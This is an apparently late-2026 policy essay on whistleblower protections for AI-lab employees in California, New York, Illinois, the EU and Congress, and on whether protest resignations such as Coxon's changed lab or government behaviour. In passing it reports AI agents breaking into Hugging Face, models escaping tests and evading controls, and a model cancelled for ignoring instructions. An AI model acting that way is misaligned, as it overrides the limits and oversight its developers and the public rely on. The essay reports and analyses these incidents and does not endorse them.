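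Legal protection depends on who receives a disclosure as well as what it contains. Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects disclosure to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A covered employee can go to the Attorney General without first raising the problem with her managers, a step De George's test would normally have required. The section doesn't mention the press or the public, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

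The violation rule is simpler and protects every employee, including pretraining researchers and accountants. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 added to the violations they can report. A lab breaks the law if it misses the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A large developer also breaks it by failing to comply with its own published safety framework.

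A lab can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. If it punishes her and she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can intervene before the case ends and can order the lab to pay her lawyers.

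State fines are a much weaker deterrent. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, while a lab that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Anyone who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any in which they are accused. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section if her manager identified and punished her.

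SB 53 uses the word "employee" throughout and does not say whether it protects people who have left. Someone whose lab fires her for an earlier report can presumably sue, or the protection would be useless. The law is much less certain to help a researcher who resigns in May and first writes to the Attorney General in June. Courts must construe the Act "liberally," which would help her argument, but she would be safer reporting before she resigns. METR advises people to consult a lawyer before making a disclosure and lists organisations that can help them find or pay for one.

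### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds almost no direct protection for whistleblowers. The version the governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The March 2026 amendment removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

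New York employees still have the state's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to even one person. The RAISE Act also creates new duties for labs, and staff can report breaches of those duties under the general law.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on the same day as New York's law, goes further. Its section on covered employees closely follows California's but adds Illinois's emergency management agency as a recipient of disclosures. It also amends the general Illinois Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new law.

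That sentence doesn't specify a recipient, although the neighbouring provisions specify government agencies, courts or supervisors. METR concludes that it may protect someone who goes to the press or the public. That reading is plausible, but no court has tested it, and it would only cover disclosures of violations, so it wouldn't protect an employee who told a newspaper about an alarming but lawful training run. In Illinois, the duty to publish and follow a safety framework doesn't begin until 2028, so employees will have no breach of it to disclose before then.

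Illinois's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten at least 50 deaths, and the employee doesn't have to work on safety. In these respects, an ordinary engineer has better protection in Illinois than in California, where the main labs are.

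### The European Union and Congress

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports that a company has infringed the Act. The directive explicitly protects former workers and contractors, and it also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer reprisals. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely to happen.

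An employee needs a breach of law to report, but the EU's AI Act makes breaches easier to find than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 mostly requires labs to publish their precautions and follow them. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which METR says include loss of control. An employee could therefore argue that her lab's failure to reduce a serious danger violates the Act.

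An employee covered by the EU's whistleblower directive can report directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for this. The directive also protects going public, as a last resort. She must normally have reported to the authorities first and received no appropriate response in time, usually within three months. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach or she would face retaliation for reporting it to them. METR notes that these protections apply to people whose contracts fall under EU law. That excludes Google DeepMind's staff in London and most lab staff in San Francisco.

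Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security failure that might let somebody steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public. On that account, it would protect a researcher who reported that her lab was ignoring a specific danger, even if the lab had broken no existing law.

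In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so the change may not hurt it.

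Congress could also displace the state laws. A House package would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of a lawmaker who helped write it, cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Saxena's summary of the replacement duties mentions incident reports and outside review, but not whistleblowers. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws and include whistleblower protection, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress replaced the state laws without such protection, AI lab employees in California might be less protected than they are now.

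### Three statements under California's law

Coxon's warning is a useful first test of SB 53. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his claim that AI could "kill us all in a decade." This test assumes, as METR does, that the law covers both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The extinction Coxon warned of would exceed the statute's threshold of 50 deaths, and a model that evades control is on the statute's list. But the danger he described is hard to call specific, because it comes from an industry-wide race towards systems that don't exist yet. He reported no violation of law. He was probably not a covered employee for most of his time at Anthropic, although he had moved to safety research a week before he resigned. He also made his statement on X, so section 1107.1 would not have covered it even if it had met every other condition.

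He could have come closer to a protected disclosure with a more specific warning. For example, a covered employee might tell the Attorney General that her lab plans to let a particular model design its successor next spring, that the model has evaded its controls in tests, and that the lab has no method for keeping the successor under control. That is still a prediction, but it concerns one company's plan and a danger named in the statute.

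Suppose a researcher tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a deadly virus, but her lab releases it and publicly reports that it passed the test. She has a specific danger to report, although nobody has been hurt. She can also report an apparent violation, because the lab has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The lab could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, perhaps because a second test contradicted the first. A colleague in marketing who saw both the test results and the public report could report the false statement too, even though she isn't a covered employee. If the failed test had measured how often the model was rude to customers, SB 53 would protect neither of them.

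A large developer's framework might require outside evaluators to test every new model for two weeks before release. If the developer releases a model after three days of testing, any employee can report this to the Attorney General, even if she thinks the model is harmless, because failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation.

The lab could avoid the violation by changing its framework first, which SB 53 allows if a large developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic publicly removed its pledge to pause and gave reasons, so an employee who reported only that change would probably have had no violation to report. She could still believe that the company had broken its word, but she would have to argue that on grounds other than SB 53.

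| Statement | Danger or violation? | Protected if sent to the Attorney General? | Protected if posted on X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's general warning | Probably neither | Probably not | No |
| A dangerous test result that the lab concealed with a false report | Both | Yes | Not explicitly |
| A breach of the published framework | Violation | Yes | Not explicitly |

A statement can be lawful without whistleblower protection. Coxon gave opinions and apparently disclosed no trade secrets, so he needed much less protection than the researcher with the virus results would. If she posted her documents on X, the lab could sue her for breach of contract, and SB 53 would not clearly help her.

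These rules don't establish whether a person was right to leave. An employee in California can normally resign at any time and for any reason, and no statute requires her to show a danger first. Whistleblower law limits how a company can punish or silence her for passing on information. It can protect someone who reports a real violation out of spite, because the test concerns her evidence, not her motives. Coxon's failure to meet the test for protected disclosure therefore doesn't show that he should have stayed at Anthropic.

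### Whether protection should be wider

The main argument for wider protection is that an AI company can create a grave danger without breaking any law. No American law sets a maximum acceptable chance of losing control of a model, so a lab could expect a 5 percent chance of disaster, publish an honest account of its reasoning and still comply with SB 53. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law leaves employees with a moral responsibility far greater than the labs' legal one, because employees have to say what the risks are. Yet many of them can't be confident that the law will protect them if they report a danger.

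Labs often hire contractors to attack their models and find weaknesses, but California's law generally doesn't cover them, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. A contractor may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous and have less protection than the employee she reports it to. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Senator Coons's office (2025) that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public. Contractors and people who recently resigned have such knowledge too.

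Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages reports to the government. A researcher may well decide to say nothing, too, if she is unsure whether a danger is "specific and substantial," whether it would kill more than 50 people, or whether her job is covered.

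The strongest argument against wider protection concerns publication. An employee who wants to prove that a model can help make a virus might post the model's answer where anybody could read it. If she published details of a security weakness, they could help a foreign government steal the model before the lab fixed the flaw. She may not realise the material is dangerous, and nobody can recall it once it is public. Managers who expect leaks may also show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer employees able to notice a problem.

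Unfounded claims are a smaller worry. The requirement of reasonable cause excludes reckless accusations but not honest mistakes. For example, a safety researcher might see one alarming result, miss the later test that explained it and accuse her colleagues of a cover-up. If she tells the Attorney General, an investigator can ask for the second test before anyone's reputation suffers, whereas if she tells the public, people who hear the accusation may never hear the correction.

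Both objections are much weaker against confidential reports to a competent authority. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. There is a good case for letting contractors and former employees make such reports, and for dropping the 50-death threshold, since an official can ignore a trivial complaint.

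A confidential channel is useful only if somebody acts on the reports. The Institute for Law & AI says California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab hasn't broken the law, and that the state needs specialised expertise to judge these risks. An employee could therefore follow every rule and accurately report a real danger without anyone acting on it. The EU allows publication when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. That seems better than California's law, which doesn't address publication, though an employee who publishes should still leave out anything that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model.

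Security concerns don't justify labs stopping people from criticising them. A former employee who calls the company reckless without revealing anything about its models doesn't make them easier to steal or misuse. Legislators could therefore ban non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about AI risk without exposing trade secrets.

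## Whether resignations change what labs and governments do

Two senators responded to Coxon's warning within a day, even though California's whistleblower law would probably not have protected it. Within a week, the heads of rival labs had said that AI development should slow down, but by early December the United States still had no binding federal limit on it. The warning clearly drew attention to the danger, but it is much harder to show that it changed what anyone did, because most of what followed had begun before he resigned.

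### Before and after Coxon's post

The main events of 2026 happened in this order:

- **June:** Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill on the safety of frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
- **July:** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models (Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).
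- **July and August:** OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after their models escaped from tests. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported.
- **8 September:** Coxon posted his thread.
- **9 September:** Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on television. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.
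- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier." Sam Altman agreed with him.
- **23 September:** Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill. Hours later, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down.
- **29 September:** Six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.
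- **3 November:** Democrats won both houses of Congress.

Cruz's response is the best evidence that Coxon reached a politician with some power over the matter. He had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning," according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But he said it reminded him of a podcast the year before, on which Elon Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity, so the thread seems to have revived a worry he already had. Ted Lieu, one of the congressmen behind the kill switch bill, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing it. One resignation probably adds little to the case for a bill that already exists.

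Sanders had been working on his legislation before Coxon resigned. It would ban superintelligence, create a Cabinet department for AI and send some offenders to prison for up to 20 years, and it probably took more than two weeks to draft. Coxon may have helped it find supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two current employees who endorsed it, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Both were able to object while staying at their companies.

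Coxon's effect on Congress is also hard to separate from that of the colleagues who backed him. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm to "Anthropic insiders' warnings," in the plural. That week's news included a 10 percent figure from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. But he gave the figure in reply to Coxon, so he might have said nothing that week if Coxon had stayed.

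### Amodei's essay

Amodei published his essay four days after the thread and reached much the same diagnosis. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes him as writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The timing and similarity could suggest that Coxon had pressured him into publishing the essay.

Amodei's essay doesn't name Coxon, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He credited two other developments with convincing him: AI systems' growing role in building their successors, and the Hugging Face attack. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he said he had changed his mind over recent months. He thought people could easily underestimate the attack because nobody was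 hurt and it did little financial damage. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's essay doesn't mention Coxon, but that is weak evidence that Coxon didn't influence it, because a chief executive has an obvious motive not to credit an employee who has just called his company irresponsible. The essay's 3,800 words and detailed plan make it more likely that Amodei had been thinking about the subject for some time. I suspect Coxon affected when Amodei published the essay and how many people read it, while the summer's incidents had more influence on its content.

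Amodei also softened the accusation in public. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he told CNN Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but was criticising the speed of the whole industry. But Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. He had also called Anthropic the more responsible of the two and had named no decision for Amodei to defend, which made it easy for Amodei to agree with him. Amodei would have found it much harder to agree if Coxon had said that Anthropic had skipped a safety test.

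Anthropic committed to only one part of the plan without waiting for others. It would give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and roughly the access that its own risk teams have, and let them publish findings it disliked. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could matter a good deal because it answers Joe Benton's complaint that the public can't see inside the labs. But Infobae fairly points out that labs can let outsiders watch without slowing down.

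The rest depended on other people. Competitors would need an exemption from antitrust law before they could agree on limits, and democracies would have to negotiate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

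Four weeks after the essay, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. That delay isn't unreasonable for an arrangement involving trade secrets, but it means OpenAI had not yet carried out the clearest commitment that followed Coxon's post.

### Data centres and the election

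Public hostility to data centres is a rival explanation for much of the political response, because it gave politicians reasons to be tough on AI companies before most of them had heard of Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both earlier welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

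In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show whether people feared extinction or higher electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. These might slow the labs slightly by making computing power scarcer, but they don't require any lab to test a model or to stop it from designing its successor.

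The federal government did much less. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the September accord as mostly voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits. The government's own testing centre was poorly equipped to check on the companies. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

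The new Congress may do more, but Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him would be hard. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 and at least 259, so even if they all voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass popular measures, perhaps including whistleblower protection for AI staff. That would be a real change, though much smaller than the temporary ban Coxon suggested.

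### Reach and the availability cascade

Coxon's thread drew over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's, in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's letter drew roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. (Some reports gave Coxon's figure as a number of people, but one person can account for several views.) Leike had run the team he was describing and made a more specific complaint, yet Coxon's thread got about sixteen times as many views. Seniority and detail therefore don't explain the difference, and Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's timing was right.

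He also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, the "availability cascade," an idea of the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Suppose a woman reads that a researcher has quit in fear and tells her brother. The next day he hears the same story from two colleagues and starts to find it convincing, though all three got it from one post. When he repeats it, some people believe it because so many others seem to, while others hide their doubts to avoid looking foolish or callous. The belief spreads without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

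A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. If a million people repost a thread and none of them has worked at Anthropic, the only firsthand account is still the original one.

Wide attention to a resignation can indirectly produce evidence. It gave people at the labs a chance to confirm or contradict what Coxon wrote about them, and Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed it. Their confirmation supports his account of his colleagues, but not his forecast.

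Attention may also fade before it produces a law. Kuran and Sunstein worried about the opposite problem, that officials would rush to regulate whatever danger people were talking about and neglect worse ones. Someone who resigns to change policy has reason to worry about both problems, and a specific proposal would help with either.

### Officials who resigned in protest

Political resignations have a longer record than those from AI labs. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied nearly four hundred senior officials who left the American federal government between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly, and some of those who left quietly disagreed strongly with what the government was doing.

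Weisband and Franck explained the silence partly by comparing Washington with London. A British minister who resigns in protest normally keeps a seat in Parliament, so he can explain himself there and may later return to office. An American official who resigned in protest lost his platform along with his job, and seldom held an equally senior post again. Presidents preferred people they could rely on not to embarrass them.

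AI researchers are closer to the British ministers, at least while their skills are in demand. Leike went straight to a rival, and Benton and Josh Engels went to an evaluator that the labs consult. This may be one reason researchers protest more openly than officials did. However, the comparison is more useful for explaining why people speak or keep quiet than for judging whether speaking works. Weisband and Franck's officials had also held public office, so voters had a stronger claim to an explanation.

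The Watergate resignations show how resigning can change what a government does. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening, but after a public outcry Nixon soon agreed to hand over tapes he had been withholding and accepted a new prosecutor. The public could see exactly which order Richardson had refused, and Congress and the courts had the power to act on it. Coxon had no comparable order to point to, and no authority yet has clear power to stop what he was objecting to.

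### Project Maven and what Google did next

Google's staff won the best-known victory of this kind in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned.

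On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest very probably caused this reversal, since Google had been pursuing military work and changed course within weeks of the letter. It is much less clear what the resignations added. Losing a dozen people mattered little to a company of about 85,000, but their departure may have made the other signatures look more like a threat.

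The protest changed Google's conduct but did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, after less than seven years, and signed its classified Pentagon deal in April 2026 despite Alex Turner's petition.

Google staff were in a weaker position in 2026 than in 2018. Nearly 5 percent of the workforce signed in 2018, while about 0.3 percent signed the main letter against the 2026 deal. Maven was also a small contract that Google could give up with little loss. By 2026, as Anthropic had found, refusing the Pentagon could do a company far more harm.

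### Whether companies fear losing their staff

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks outside criticism and staff pressure have a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort put into them, partly because companies fear losing talent. If he is right about the reason, a company will probably give way when its critics include people it can't easily replace and losing them would hurt it more than doing what they want.

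Project Maven fits this pattern, as does OpenAI's 2024 reversal of its exit terms. But newspapers were covering both disputes at the time, and a publicly embarrassed company may back down even if no employees threaten to leave.

Wiblin describes a more recent, partial concession. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on frontier AI. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states. By Wiblin's account, it offered to let them set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them stop a company from training a model, the more important power because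 it could halt Anthropic's own work.

Fear of losing talent didn't stop Google from signing with the Pentagon or OpenAI from dismissing three safety researchers on the same day. OpenAI said publicly that it had valued the researchers, which suggests it cared what the remaining staff thought, but it didn't reinstate them.

In these few cases, companies gave way when they had fairly little to lose and mostly refused otherwise. A lab would lose more by slowing the development of a frontier model than by granting almost anything else its employees could ask for. The most promising counterexample is Anthropic, which by Shaya Zarkesh's account has delayed its next large pretraining run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety. If staff pressure contributed to that, it achieved more than the Maven protest did. But the summer's incidents, Amodei's own change of mind and the prospect of regulation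 could each have led to the same decision.

### What a lab loses

OpenAI lost a good deal of safety expertise in 2024. It dissolved the Superalignment team within days of Leike and Ilya Sutskever leaving, and moved the remaining members to other groups. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI, roughly 16 were left. Kokotajlo was a critic who had resigned from OpenAI, and not everyone he counted as gone had left over safety, but losing even roughly half would be serious for such a small field.

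The public may still benefit from the expertise of people who leave a lab. At METR, Benton and Engels can use what they know about frontier labs to examine several companies. The most expertise is lost when people leave the field altogether, as Coxon said he would, or when their knowledge was useful only inside one company. For example, someone who remembers why an earlier safeguard failed may be hard to replace, even with a better researcher.

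The loss of influence is harder to measure, because successful objections, such as a researcher persuading her manager to delay a launch by a month, often leave no public trace. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why such people matter. The company found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Employees had to run the tests and report the results, and managers had to take them seriously. If its most careful testers had all resigned, OpenAI might have released the model.

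Departures could also leave a lab with a more uniform staff, particularly if those who object most leave first, as Albert Hirschman predicted. Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 think the work is too dangerous. Ten of them resign, and because worried people now avoid the company, only one of the ten replacements shares their view. The worried group has shrunk from 20 to 11, so each member has fewer colleagues to sign a memo with. A lab known for its safety work may offset such losses by continuing to attract worried people. Anonymous staff surveys, repeated over several years, would show whether labs are becoming more uniform.

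One resignation can also embolden those who stay. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote in response to Coxon that it was "hard to overstate" how dangerous it was to speed towards recursive self-improvement. On 10 September her colleague Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. The next day Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, for reasons it says were unrelated to their raising concerns.
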